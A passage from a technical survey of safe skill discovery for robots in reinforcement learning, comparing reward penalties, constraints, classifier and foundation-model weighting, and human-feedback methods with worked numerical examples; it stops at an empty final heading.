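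These results show that the skills were useful, but they give little evidence of how well the constraint worked. The paper reports neither the number of falls nor the time spent in unsafe states. Its real-robot figures come from two training runs, and a person had to return the robot to the training area whenever it left.

### Adding penalties to the reward: SLAC

A simpler approach subtracts a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour from the intrinsic reward. In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) did this for Tiago, a wheeled robot with two arms. They trained skills in a rough simulation, which took less than 20 minutes to build for each scene. The real robot then learned tasks by choosing among those skills.

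Each SLAC skill has several parts, and each part controls one aspect of the scene, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera. The intrinsic reward is high when discriminators can recognise each part from the aspect it should control, and slightly lower if they can also recognise it from the others. To this SLAC adds a safety term:

r_safe = −0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2 · 1[collision] − 0.05 · 1[excessive force]

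The first two terms penalise large actions and abrupt changes of action, and the last two penalise every step with a collision or excessive force. Hu and colleagues used the same weights in all their environments.

A penalty of 0.2 deters collisions only if the agent gains less than 0.2 in intrinsic reward from them. Suppose a collision makes one part of the skill easier to recognise and raises the discriminator's confidence from 0.7 to 0.9. The intrinsic reward then rises by log 0.9 − log 0.7, about 0.25, more than the penalty. If the confidence instead rises to 0.9 from 0.25, which is chance for a part with four possible values, the gain is about 1.28, more than six times the penalty.

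Nevertheless, the robot had few accidents. The table shows the results of 50 minutes of real-world training on each of four tasks: wiping a whiteboard, wiping it from behind an obstacle, pushing rubbish onto a tray and sweeping rubbish into a bag. SERL learns from scratch on the real robot, while RLPD learns the task in simulation and then continues on the real robot.

| Task | SLAC: successes in 10 trials, violations in training | SERL | RLPD |
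|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteboard | 9, with 1 violation | 0, with 8 | 4, with 34 |
| Whiteboard with obstacle | 8, with 4 | 0, with 22 | 2, with 37 |
| Tray | 9, with 0 | 0, with 6 | 3, with 26 |
| Bag | 7, with 0 | 0, with 9 | 0, with 33 |

The safety term may not be the main reason for this difference. Each SLAC skill runs for 50 steps, so the task policy made only about 600 choices in 30,000 steps, while SERL chose a new movement at every step. Hu and colleagues tested SLAC without several of its components but never without the safety term. A penalty can only teach the robot to avoid hazards that it meets during training, and four of the five violations occurred in the task with an obstacle, which was absent from the training simulation.

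### A separate critic for each reward: SLIM

Penalties are also hard to balance when rewards differ in scale. In *SLIM*, Emukpere, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube and move it in many directions. They combined LSD's diversity reward with a safety reward of −1 in every unsafe state and a reaching reward of 1/(distance² + a small constant), which draws the gripper towards the cube. If distances are in metres, the reaching reward at 10 centimetres is close to 100 per step, so simply adding the rewards would make the safety reward almost irrelevant.

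SLIM trains a separate critic for each of its three rewards and combines them only when it updates the policy. It uses each critic to compute an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. It then rescales each set of advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the batch, and adds the three with equal weight. Rescaling gives rare violations more influence. If one step in a thousand has a safety advantage of −1 and the rest have 0, the −1 becomes about −32. But SLIM has no setting for how much danger is tolerable, so it is still a penalty method.

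In tests with random skills, SLIM spent as much of its time in safe states as SASD and moved the cube to many more parts of the workspace. SASD learned to push the cube safely but never to lift it, while LSD often knocked it off the table. Summing the three rewards gave less variety than SLIM, even after Emukpere and colleagues put them on similar scales.

SLIM's advantage over SASD probably comes more from the reaching reward than from how it handles safety. Without that reward, SLIM behaved much like SASD, pushing safely but with little variety. When Emukpere and colleagues removed the safety reward instead, the arm moved the cube widely but overextended itself into unsafe positions.

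The version of SLIM without the safety reward is also relevant to SASD's finding that safe skills learn faster. Only this version and the full SLIM efficiently learned both downstream tasks, positioning and turning the cube, while SASD's skills did not. For these tasks, the ability to grasp mattered more than the safety of the skills.

Emukpere and colleagues also had SLIM's positioning controller carry the cube along six set paths and arrange three cubes in a line or a pyramid. It succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts, and at least 99.97% of states were safe. They measure safety per state, whereas Kim and colleagues count a whole episode as unsafe after one violation, so the two papers' safety rates are not comparable. All of SLIM's experiments were in simulation.

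### Removing the incentive to move fast

LSD and METRA reward a robot for going as far as possible, so the intrinsic reward itself causes part of the danger. Atanassov and colleagues changed that reward for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The word "constrained" in their title refers to a limit on φ like LSD's, not to a safety cost.

In their method, the length of z specifies how far the robot should move through latent space during an episode of N steps. The reward is

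r = 1/(1 + σ · e), with e = ‖N · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) − z‖²

where σ sets how sharply the reward falls with the error e. Suppose that N is 300 and z is (15, 0), so the target is 0.05 per step. LSD's reward is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 for a robot that keeps to this pace and 15 × 0.17 = 2.55 for one that moves φ by 0.17 per step, about the most LSD achieved. Under the new reward, the slower robot has no error and earns 1. The faster one has an error of (51 − 15)², or 1,296, and earns about 0.07 if σ is 0.01.

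In simulation, this produced skills with average speeds spread from near 0 to 3 metres per second, whereas almost all of LSD's and METRA's skills were fast. When the robot had to reach a target using METRA's skills, it overshot several times and eventually fell. With the new skills, it slowed down and stopped at the target, and the real ANYmal accurately reached two targets, one after the other.

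Matching the length of z does not by itself keep the robot upright. When Atanassov and colleagues trained with the intrinsic reward alone, the robot fell down and rolled around. It learned to walk once they ended the episode whenever its body touched the ground. The new reward is always positive, so a robot that falls loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 300 steps remaining, that loss can reach 95, far more than most hand-set penalties. The version that ran on the real robot also needed penalties for collisions, tilting, wasted energy and jerky movement.

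### Penalties and constraints compared

With a penalty, the designer sets the weight on unsafe behaviour, whereas with a constraint, the designer sets a limit on unsafe behaviour and training adjusts the weight, called the multiplier, to meet it. The two can lead to the same policy if the designer chooses the weight at which the multiplier would settle, but for some problems, such as the earlier choice between standing and crouching, no constant weight works. The table assumes that training solves each problem exactly.

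| Approach | What the designer sets | What the solution ensures | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (SLAC, SLIM) | The price of an unsafe step | The best trade-off at that price | Any number of violations, if they raise the diversity reward enough |
| Expected-cost limit (URSA) | The largest acceptable expected cost | An expected cost within the limit | Rare but severe accidents, when the limit is above zero |
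| Limit on a safety critic (SASD) | The largest acceptable discounted chance of a violation | An average chance within the limit | Distant hazards, and further harm after the first violation |

SLIM's penalty matched SASD's constraint in the only direct comparison, so the experiments do not show that constraints are safer in practice. Their main advantage is that they are easier to set. If a designer changes the diversity reward, the multiplier adjusts, while a fixed penalty has to be tuned again.

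A limit on average cost protects poorly against rare disasters. Suppose one skill causes one light contact in every episode, and another causes none in 99 episodes and 100 in the next. Both average one contact per episode. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) instead constrains the average cost of the worst episodes, known as conditional value at risk. Over the worst 5% of episodes, the first skill averages one contact and the second averages 20. The method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 standard safety tasks, but these tasks used ordinary rewards rather than skill discovery.

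When even one violation is unacceptable, the designer needs to set the limit to zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that existing constrained methods either keep violating this limit or become safe but perform the task very poorly. In skill discovery, the equivalent of poor performance would be a set of skills in which the agent barely moves.

### Violations during training

None of these methods by itself prevents violations during training. A safety critic has to learn which states lead to danger, and without earlier data it learns this from violations. A multiplier rises only after the estimated cost has exceeded the limit, and a penalty changes the policy only after the robot has incurred it. In SASD's experiment, if half of the first episodes were unsafe, 16,000 parallel robots would have produced 8,000 unsafe episodes in one round. These are harmless in a simulator, but they rule out training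 the same way on hardware.

Even a trained critic tends to underestimate danger. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a key cause of constraint violations during training. The policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so it favours those whose cost the critic has underestimated. For example, if ten actions each carry a true risk of 0.10 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the action that looks safest will have a predicted risk of about 0.02 on average. To counteract this, the paper's method stores unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them, but the agent must still visit some unsafe states first.

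A team training on hardware can move most violations into a simulator, as SLAC does, but hazards missing from the simulator remain. The team can also train a safety critic beforehand and reuse it for new tasks, as in earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues. To stop an unsafe action before the robot carries it out, the team needs a separate filter that overrides the policy, and this filter is only as reliable as its model of the robot.

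## Weighting the intrinsic reward by examples, videos or foundation-model scores

To write a cost function, a designer must define unsafe states in terms of measurements such as joint angles. This is easy for a joint limit but hard for an awkward gait, and harder still if the robot has only a camera. The designer can instead supply examples or a description, which a classifier or a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as ChatGPT) uses to weight the intrinsic reward by how desirable the behaviour is.

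### Restricting discovery to what sets an expert apart

Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021), in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, used examples in a simpler way, to decide which differences between skills should count. They recorded the states that a trained expert visited and those that a randomly acting policy visited, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier saw only a short summary of each state, e = χs, where the matrix χ reduced the cheetah's 17 measurements to 3 or 5 numbers. Training adjusted χ together with the classifier, so the summary kept the information that distinguishes an expert. They then discarded the classifier and ran DIAYN with a discriminator that saw only the summary:

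r = log q(z|χs′) − log p(z)

A difference between skills earns no reward unless it appears in the summary. Klemsdal and colleagues trained 50 cheetah skills in each of five runs. With plain DIAYN, the skill that went furthest forwards covered 77 units on average, and the one that went furthest backwards covered 10. With a five-number summary, these distances rose to 121 and 129.

Although the expert had only run forwards, the summary preserved information about motion, so DIAYN rewarded skills for moving in either direction. Similarly, if the expert differs from the random policy by staying upright, the summary will retain the body's angle, and a skill that lies upside down will be as recognisable as one that stands. The method focuses discovery on relevant measurements but can't specify which of their values are unwanted.

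Most of the cheetah's skills still barely moved, and the method did not help the ant. The ant's best skills covered about 0.3 units, whereas a good walker covers hundreds. Klemsdal and colleagues found that the ant's summary captured the speeds of individual joints as well as the speed of the body. The ant could therefore make a skill recognisable more easily by twitching a joint than by learning to walk.

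### Learning a weight from eight videos

In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim and colleagues kept the classifier and used its output to weight the intrinsic reward. Their method, DoDont, learns from videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour, without records of actions or rewards. The abstract gives the number of videos as fewer than eight, but the standard locomotion set-up used eight, four of each kind.

In the first stage, a classifier p̂(s,s′) looks at two successive video frames and estimates the probability that they come from a wanted video. The label y is 1 for wanted videos and 0 for unwanted ones, and training minimises

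−E[ y log p̂(s,s′) + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂(s,s′)) ]

A classifier output of 0.9 for a pair of frames from a wanted video adds about 0.11 to the loss, and an output of 0.1 adds about 2.30. Kim and colleagues then freeze the classifier.

The second stage builds the classifier into a distance-maximising method, METRA. In the original formulation, the classifier serves as the distance function, so the map φ may move by at most p̂(s,s′) in each step, instead of by 1. The version that Kim and colleagues recommend restores METRA's limit of 1 and puts the classifier in the reward:

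r = p̂(s,s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

They derive this version from the original by rescaling φ, but the two are not strictly equivalent. Suppose a robot can get from A to B in ten running steps, each with a weight of 1, or in ten rolling steps, each with a weight of 0.1, and stands upright at both ends. If the weight limits φ, then φ must satisfy the limit along both routes, so it can place A and B at most 1 apart. The reward depends only on the endpoints, so running and rolling earn the same. If the weight multiplies the reward instead, φ can place A and B 10 apart, in which case running earns 10 and rolling earns 1.

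The multiplied version also did better in practice. On the four-legged robot, the original version performed poorly early in training and took a long time to recover. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having no influence on the reward until φ has learned to reflect its output.

A designer who implements DoDont should check the range of the classifier's output. Kim and colleagues bound it with a tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, but the loss needs values between 0 and 1. If a standard sigmoid follows the tanh, the weight can only lie between about 0.27 and 0.73, so the agent still earns more than a third as much reward for an unwanted move as for a wanted one.

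### Multiplying the reward or adding to it

Suppose running in the direction of z earns an intrinsic reward of 1 per step and rolling in that direction earns 3. The table compares three ways of discouraging rolling.

| Behaviour | Intrinsic reward | Multiplied by a weight of 1 if wanted, 0 if not | Penalty of 1 if unwanted | Bonus of 1 if wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs along z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
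| Rolls along z | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rolls against z | −3 | 0 | −4 | −3 |

With a weight of 0, rolling earns nothing, however diverse it is. Rolling still earns twice as much as running if a penalty of 1 is subtracted instead. The penalty would have to exceed 2 for running to earn more, and the size required changes during training as φ changes. With the bonus, rolling also earns more than running, and the robot is rewarded even for standing still. Multiplication doesn't reward standing still, because a robot that doesn't move has no intrinsic reward.

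However, rolling earns less than running only if its weight is below one third. At a weight of 0.5, rolling would still earn 1.5, more than running.

Kim and colleagues tested both approaches on a cheetah that was meant to stay out of the left half of its track. None of the additive versions they tried worked as well as multiplication. They acknowledge that an additive version might do as well with careful tuning, so the experiment mainly shows that multiplication is easier to set up.

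### What DoDont learned

To teach running, Kim and colleagues used videos of running robots as examples of desired behaviour and videos of random actions as examples of undesired behaviour. The four-legged robot learned to run upright in all directions, even though the videos showed only a few. One video of each kind was enough for it to learn to run. Multiplying METRA's reward by the simulator's own running reward also worked on the cheetah, but on the four-legged robot, which has more joints to coordinate, that reward was much less effective than the classifier.

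In a more direct safety test, the unwanted videos showed rolling and flipping, and DoDont's robots learned to run while largely avoiding both. A hand-written weight, the running reward minus a reward for flipping or rolling, failed on the cheetah. Kim and colleagues explain that normal running sometimes tilted the body enough to trigger the flipping term, which discouraged running.

One experiment treated the left side of the environment as hazardous and used videos of robots going left as unwanted examples. METRA explored both sides, while DoDont stayed mostly on the right. A hand-written weight of 1 on the safe side and 0 on the other performed better than both. If the designer can write the rule in one line and the robot can measure its position, a classifier only adds errors.

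To make the videos of desired locomotion, Kim and colleagues trained an expert on the true task reward for more than 2 million steps, so they already had the reward formula that the videos were meant to replace. They acknowledge that footage of the same robot in the same surroundings is often unavailable. Their experiments show that a classifier can learn from a few videos which behaviour is desired, but they don't show that a team without a working controller could obtain such videos.

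Kim and colleagues also applied the weight to recorded data, from which a policy can learn without running the robot. Across four simulated robots, the weighted method performed better on average than the unweighted one. The videos of wanted behaviour showed the same tasks that the researchers later used for testing, which gave DoDont an advantage.

### Asking a foundation model for the score

FoG, the method that Yang and colleagues present in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, replaces the videos with a verbal description. It also multiplies METRA's reward by a score:

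r = f(s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

The score f(s′) is 1 if the new state matches the description and lower otherwise (0 in most of the experiments).

When the robot's state is given as joint angles and position, Yang and colleagues describe these measurements to ChatGPT or Claude and ask for a short Python function. For the cheetah, they asked for a test of whether the robot had flipped over. The resulting function returns 1, meaning flipped, if the body's angle exceeds 90 degrees in either direction, so FoG needs the opposite value as its score. The language model writes the function once, and training runs it at every step.

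The designer should still test such code. If the simulator does not reset the angle after a full turn, a cheetah that has rolled once and landed on its feet has an angle of 360 degrees, and the function classifies it as flipped. Testing whether the cosine of the angle is negative would avoid this error.

If the robot has only camera images, FoG uses CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors and places matching pairs close together. The designer writes one sentence describing the wanted behaviour and another describing the unwanted behaviour. For the cheetah, these were "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "The simulated two-leg robot flips over". The score is 1 if the image has a higher cosine similarity to the first sentence than to the second. In the main experiments, FoG scored every second frame and reused each score for the frame after it. Training took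 about 1.5 times as long as METRA's.

Yang and colleagues also tried a graded score, calculated from the similarities c₁ and c₂ to the wanted and unwanted sentences:

f = e^c₁ / (e^c₁ + e^c₂)

It performed poorly, probably because wanted and unwanted images get similar scores. If the similarities are 0.26 and 0.21, the score is 0.512, and if they are reversed, it is 0.488, so a wanted image gets only about 5% more than an unwanted one. The yes-or-no score turns even a small difference into a large one, but it ignores how close the decision was.

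### FoG's results and the comparison with DoDont

FoG trained a cheetah to move without rolling and an ant to stay in the northern half of the plane, using joint measurements as input. With camera images as input, the cheetah flipped in more than 70% of episodes under METRA and more than 35% under DoDont, while FoG had the lowest rate of the seven methods. All three covered similar stretches of the track, so FoG did not avoid flips simply by standing still. Each result comes from three training runs.

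The comparison does not show that FoG is better than DoDont as its developers used it, because Yang and colleagues changed the set-up:

| | DoDont in the original flipping test | DoDont in the comparison with FoG |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the policy | Joint measurements | Camera images |
| Floor in the classifier's images | Plain | Coloured |
| Source of the wanted videos | Experts trained on the task reward | Trained FoG agents |
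| Outcome on the cheetah | Ran, and mostly avoided flipping | Flipped in more than 35% of episodes |

Yang and colleagues wanted every method to work from images alone, which is a reasonable requirement for a robot that has only a camera. With only images, METRA needs a coloured floor to locate the robot, and DoDont's classifier used the same colours as a shortcut. The comparison therefore favours FoG when there are no joint measurements, but it doesn't show which method is better when those measurements are available.

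To test whether agents avoid hazardous areas, Yang and colleagues described the dangerous side by its floor colour. The cheetah and the four-legged robot both clearly favoured the safe side when trained with FoG. DoDont worked well for the four-legged robot but not for the cheetah, where its classifier gave uncertain predictions for the starting states. A hand-written rule worked best, as it had in DoDont's own experiments.

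Both papers measure success by subtracting the hazardous area covered from the safe area covered. A set of skills that covers 20 safe cells and 5 hazardous ones scores the same as one that covers 15 safe cells and no hazardous ones, so the score is a poor indicator of how often a robot enters hazardous areas.

### Errors on states outside the examples

In the comparison with FoG, the classifier had reached more than 97% accuracy on its training videos when Yang and colleagues stopped training it, but it still gave high scores to flipped postures it had not seen. High accuracy on eight videos is weak evidence of how the classifier will score new states, and skill discovery is designed to reach states that differ from those already visited. *COLLIE*, which uses a similar weight based on human labels, also argues that separately trained classifiers tend to overfit when examples are scarce.

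Kim and colleagues knew about the floor-colour problem, so for tests of posture and movement they showed the classifier videos with a plain floor and gave the policy joint measurements. This works in a simulator, which can draw the same scene with either floor. On a real robot, a designer would need videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour in the same places, so that the background doesn't reveal the label.

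Yang and colleagues used CLIP to automatically label video frames as wanted or unwanted, then trained DoDont's classifier on those labels. The classifier was only about 70% accurate, and the cheetah flipped in half of its episodes.

### Prompts that do not measure what they describe

A description can guide skill discovery even when nobody can define the behaviour precisely. Yang and colleagues used FoG to train a "twisted" humanoid, and ten people who compared its videos with METRA's chose FoG's as more twisted 90% of the time. For a running posture, with the humanoid held upright by a string, the figure was 70%.

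Combining descriptions was less successful. In one experiment, the cheetah received a score of 1 only when it both avoided flipping and stayed off the right side of the track. It learned not to flip but ignored the other condition. In some cases, combining several descriptions restricted exploration so much that the robot learned not to move.

A prompt can also appear to work for the wrong reason. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used CLIP to compare images from a simulated race car with four captions about safe driving and four about danger. A confidence score based on the difference began to fall about 20 steps before a collision, as it might if CLIP were detecting the hazard. However, the score fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and by only 0.34 when it was close, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

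They then negated the safe captions, and the similarity to those captions followed almost the same pattern over time as before (correlation 0.95). Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measured how closely the image resembled a car on a racetrack, the scene that nearly all the captions shared. The fall before collisions also depended on the camera. It appeared in the driver's view but not in the two overhead views of the same events, while in another environment it appeared only from overhead.

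These findings suggest describing wanted and unwanted behaviour in positive terms, as FoG does with "stands normally" and "flips over", instead of using the word "not". They do not show that FoG's scores are meaningless, because most of the tests used a smaller version of CLIP than FoG's, and the larger version separated the safe and dangerous captions more clearly.

Safer behaviour doesn't prove that a foundation-model score recognises danger. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added a small CLIP-based bonus to the reward of a simulated driver that already had a cost limit. The share of episodes in which costs exceeded four times the limit fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest setting, but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. In a later experiment on the hardest setting, it was 28.1% without the bonus and 19.2% with it. It was 17.6% when they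 replaced the part of the bonus that measured CLIP's confidence in each image with a constant, so the improvement did not depend on that confidence responding to what the camera saw.

FoG's flipping result passes a similar test. Multiplying METRA's reward by a constant does not change how it ranks behaviours, so plain METRA serves as the control. The cheetah flipped much more often under plain METRA than under FoG, which suggests that the score carried information about the cheetah's posture.

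### Exploiting a faulty score

Random errors are less harmful than systematic ones. Yang and colleagues reversed FoG's score at random with probability b, which gives wanted states an average weight of 1 − b and unwanted states an average weight of b. With b = 0.1, the agent still receives on average nine times as much reward for the same movement in a wanted state as in an unwanted one. The agent flipped more often as b increased, but the area it covered hardly changed.

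An agent can exploit a systematic error. If the classifier always accepts one kind of flip, as DoDont's did in this set-up, the robot can learn that flip and collect the full reward every time. The test with random errors therefore understates the risk from a model that consistently misjudges certain postures.

FoG scores single states, which creates another loophole. A cheetah that rolls is upright for roughly half of each turn and earns the full reward during that half. If rolling changes φ more than twice as fast as running does, the cheetah still earns more by rolling. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FoG may struggle with behaviour that depends on a sequence of states. DoDont's pairs of frames capture the direction of movement, but a pair is too short to show a whole roll.

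Errors in the score matter more when it is the only reward. Yang and colleagues trained an agent this way, and it learned only static postures. CLIP's scores on recorded episodes followed the right trend but varied considerably from frame to frame. In FoG, METRA's reward supplies the incentive to move, so the score only has to distinguish good movement from bad.

### Zero reward is not a penalty

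A weight of 0 cancels the reward for an unwanted move but adds no penalty. If the robot can't yet make any wanted moves, every move earns 0 and it has nothing to learn from. FoG's four-legged robot showed a milder form of this problem. When the weight for unwanted moves was 0, the robot flipped in fewer than 20% of episodes but stayed near its starting point. Raising that weight to 0.1 eliminated the flips and let the robot explore much further.

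Raising the minimum weight too far removes the protection. On the cheetah, minimum weights of 0.5 and 0.8 led to more flips than a minimum of 0. Kim and colleagues likewise found that DoDont learned to run much more slowly when they kept its weight from falling below 0.5. A minimum of 0.1 worked for one robot and one kind of accident, so a designer should test several values.

A low weight also reduces the penalty for moving in the wrong direction. In METRA, going from A to B and back earns no net reward. In the earlier example, running from A to B earns 10, but rolling back loses only 1 because the weight is 0.1, so each round trip earns 9. On open ground the robot earns more by running straight ahead, but in an enclosed space it could keep gaining reward by repeatedly running out and rolling back.

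A zero weight also doesn't stop a robot from crossing a hazard to reach safe ground beyond it. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on safe ground and 0 per step on hazardous ground, and its path has 50 safe steps, then 10 hazardous ones, then 90 safe ones. It earns 50 if it stops at the hazard and 140 if it crosses. A penalty would have to exceed 9 per hazardous step to make crossing worse than stopping. A designer who doesn't want to guess that number can add a cost limit to the weighted reward.

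## Learning what is desired from human feedback

A designer who writes a cost function, collects videos or words a prompt has to decide before training what the agent should avoid, but skill discovery often produces behaviour nobody anticipated. People can instead judge short clips of the agent while it is learning, and the algorithm can build their judgements into the reward. People have limited time to give feedback, so the methods differ mainly in what they ask people and how much they learn from each answer.

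### From pairwise comparisons to a reward

The most common question is which of two clips is better. A clip σ is a short run of states and actions, often 25 or 50 steps long. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward r̂(s,a) to every step, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the clips' totals into a probability:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log P for the choices that people made.

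Suppose the robot walks in clip A and stumbles in clip B, and the reward model currently gives them totals of 3 and 2. It predicts that a person will prefer A with probability e³/(e³ + e²), about 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction, raising the rewards in B and lowering those in A. Because the person judges whole clips, the reward model needs many comparisons to learn which steps affected the person's choices.

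The formula depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards, so adding 5 to the reward for every step changes none of the predictions if the clips are equally long. A comparison therefore shows that one clip is better than another, but not that either is acceptable. For example, a person who sees two falls can only pick the milder one, even if both are unacceptable.

### Seeking diversity only in preferred regions

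Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, used comparisons to decide where the agent should look for skills. Their method, CDP, rescales the learned reward to lie between 0 and 1. The preferred region contains every visited state whose reward reaches a threshold β:

Ŝ = { s : r̂(s) ≥ β }

CDP repeats four steps:

1. People compare pairs of clips, and the reward model learns from their choices.
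2. The algorithm selects the visited states that belong to the preferred region.
3. A second network sorts these states into groups, one for each skill, and learns q(s|z), the probability of state s within group z.
4. The agent explores with the reward r̂(s) − log ρ(s) + log q(s|z), where ρ(s) measures how often the skill already visits s. This reward favours preferred states, unfamiliar states and states in the skill's own group.

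The final skills then train on log q(s|z) alone.

In a simulated room where the top right corner was the preferred region, CDP's skills all headed for that corner. Without a preferred region, the same procedure spread its skills across the whole room. CDP had the true reward and a complete map of the room in this test, so it did not learn from comparisons. In a second test, CDP had to learn the reward and explore for itself. It visited more high-reward states than the exploration method it builds on, even when that method also received a reward learned from comparisons.

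Hussonnois and colleagues tested CDP on a cheetah, with a simulated judge that preferred it to run backwards. CDP learned no relevant skills when it grouped states by their raw measurements. They then grouped states by the activity in the reward model's last hidden layer, which should capture what matters to the judge. The cheetah learned to run backwards at various speeds, much as it did when they chose velocity as the way to group states. The speeds varied most when the threshold β was 0.5. A lower threshold admitted skills that covered little ground, and a higher one made the skills more alike.

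The threshold is relative, a weakness it shares with all comparisons. Rescaling gives the best visited state a reward of 1, so some region always counts as preferred, even if every visited state is hazardous.

### Combining diversity and alignment throughout

CDP chooses where skills should go without judging how they get there. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, therefore apply the learned reward to every step of a skill. Their method, HaSD, adds it to LSD's diversity reward:

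r = α · r̂(s,a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

The weight α was 0.2 in all HaSD experiments. Training begins with the diversity reward alone, so that people have varied behaviour to compare.

The first experiment used a circular room with four hazardous areas. The simulated judge preferred clips in which the agent travelled far from the centre and avoided the hazards. LSD's skills covered the whole room, hazards included, while HaSD's covered most of the safe area and largely avoided the hazards. SMERL was slightly better aligned than HaSD but covered much less of the room, whether it was trained on the judge's true reward or on one learned from comparisons.

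Hussonnois and colleagues then trained a controller to reach random goals by choosing a skill at every step. They rewarded it for reaching the goal and gave it no information about hazards.

| Skills available to the controller | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL, true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL, reward learned from comparisons | 68.9% | 3.9 |
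| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD reached nearly as many goals as LSD and cut the cost by almost half. Its cost was still 6.7, so the controller could combine the skills in ways that entered hazards.

The next experiments used five robots from SafetyGymnasium, a standard collection of simulated safety tasks. In a room with hazards, HaSD achieved a better balance than LSD with the point, the simplest robot, and with a racing car. LSD failed to produce useful movement in the other three, an ordinary car, a four-legged robot and an ant, so HaSD relied mostly on the learned reward for them. That reward could still encourage movement because the simulated judge favoured distance as well as safety. In a different room, the judge preferred clips in which a box moved far from its starting point, and all five robots pushed the box to more places with HaSD than with LSD.

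A suitable α is hard to know in advance, and testing several values would normally require new feedback for each. An extension, α-HaSD, gives the policy α as an extra input and trains it on values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The user can choose α after training without giving more feedback. The skills resembled LSD's at α = 0 and became safer but less varied as α rose. The policy also worked at values between those it had trained on, such as 0.4, but not outside that range.

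This flexibility has drawbacks on hardware. If training draws the five values of α equally often, human preferences have no effect in a fifth of the episodes. The trained policy also retains the unsafe skills, which a user can trigger by setting α to 0.

### Region first or both together

CDP and HaSD fail in different ways. CDP assigns no skill to a state below the threshold, however distinctive, but it can still favour a dangerous route to a preferred state. Suppose a hazard lies between the start and a preferred corner, and the direct route takes 20 steps while the safe detour takes 30. The direct route gives the robot ten more steps in the corner, where log q(s|z) is high, and CDP's final reward has no separate penalty for crossing the hazard.

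HaSD can penalise the crossing, but α stays fixed during training, so the diversity reward may outweigh the penalty, as it can in SLAC.

In the circular room, CDP reached some of the safe goals by unsafe routes and performed worse overall than HaSD. The two methods also use different diversity rewards, so the result does not isolate the effect of restricting the region first.

The comparison with SMERL is more like-for-like, because Hussonnois and colleagues built their baselines on LSD where they could. SMERL also puts the desired behaviour first, since it rewards diversity only once the return is high enough. When they reduced the number of preference comparisons, SMERL deteriorated more than HaSD. They attribute this to SMERL first optimising a poorly learned reward. With only 40 comparisons, though, HaSD's skills were about as poorly aligned as LSD's.

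### Labels for running, jumping and walking

Comparisons are hard to make when people want several types of skill. Someone who wants a robot to run and jump cannot sensibly say whether a good run is better than a good jump. If they answer anyway, the reward model may score running above jumping, and the agent may learn many ways to run but never learn to jump.

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* replaces the comparison with a label. In its method, SRSD, a person watches one clip and either names the type of behaviour or marks the clip as irrelevant. A simple probability argument supports the change. Let p be the share of irrelevant clips, and let the remaining clips divide evenly among k wanted types. A label identifies a wanted type with probability 1 − p. For comparisons, the paper chooses one type in advance and counts a pair as informative if the first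 clip shows that type and the second does not. This has probability

q(1 − q), with q = (1 − p)/k

If half the clips are irrelevant, a label is informative 50% of the time, regardless of the number of types. A comparison is informative about 11% of the time with 4 types and 3% with 16. These two percentages understate the value of comparisons because they count only one order of each pair. The opposite order is equally informative, and including it raises them to about 22% and 6%. Choosing the type after seeing the clips would further narrow the gap between comparisons and labels.

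A network learns to predict the labels, and part of z specifies which type each skill should belong to. The reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability of that type. A probability of 0.9 gives −0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives −2.30, so behaviour that looks irrelevant is penalised rather than just unrewarded. SRSD adds this reward to one for diversity and another for exploration, and increases its weight from 0 to 1 as the labels arrive. Assigning each type an equal share of the skills prevents the agent from learning only the easiest type.

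In a two-dimensional room divided into 2 to 16 target sectors, SRSD covered the sectors fairly evenly. HaSD, adapted to handle several types, got much worse from 4 sectors onwards. The main tests used four simulated robots and 1,400 simulated judgements for each of the two methods. After fine-tuning on later tasks, SRSD was more likely than not to beat every baseline on a randomly chosen task. Before fine-tuning, its advantage over HaSD was not statistically clear.

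These tests favour the methods that use feedback, because the wanted types were the same tasks that the experimenters later used for evaluation and the baselines without feedback had no access to this information. Even with only 40 labels and no fine-tuning, however, SRSD outperformed ComSD, the skill-discovery method it builds on.

SRSD's labels do not automatically make skills safe. The cheetah learned to backflip as well as run forwards, because backflips counted as relevant. A robot's dangerous running would also count as relevant unless the person labelling it rejected it.

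### Guidance from 40 labels without a separate model

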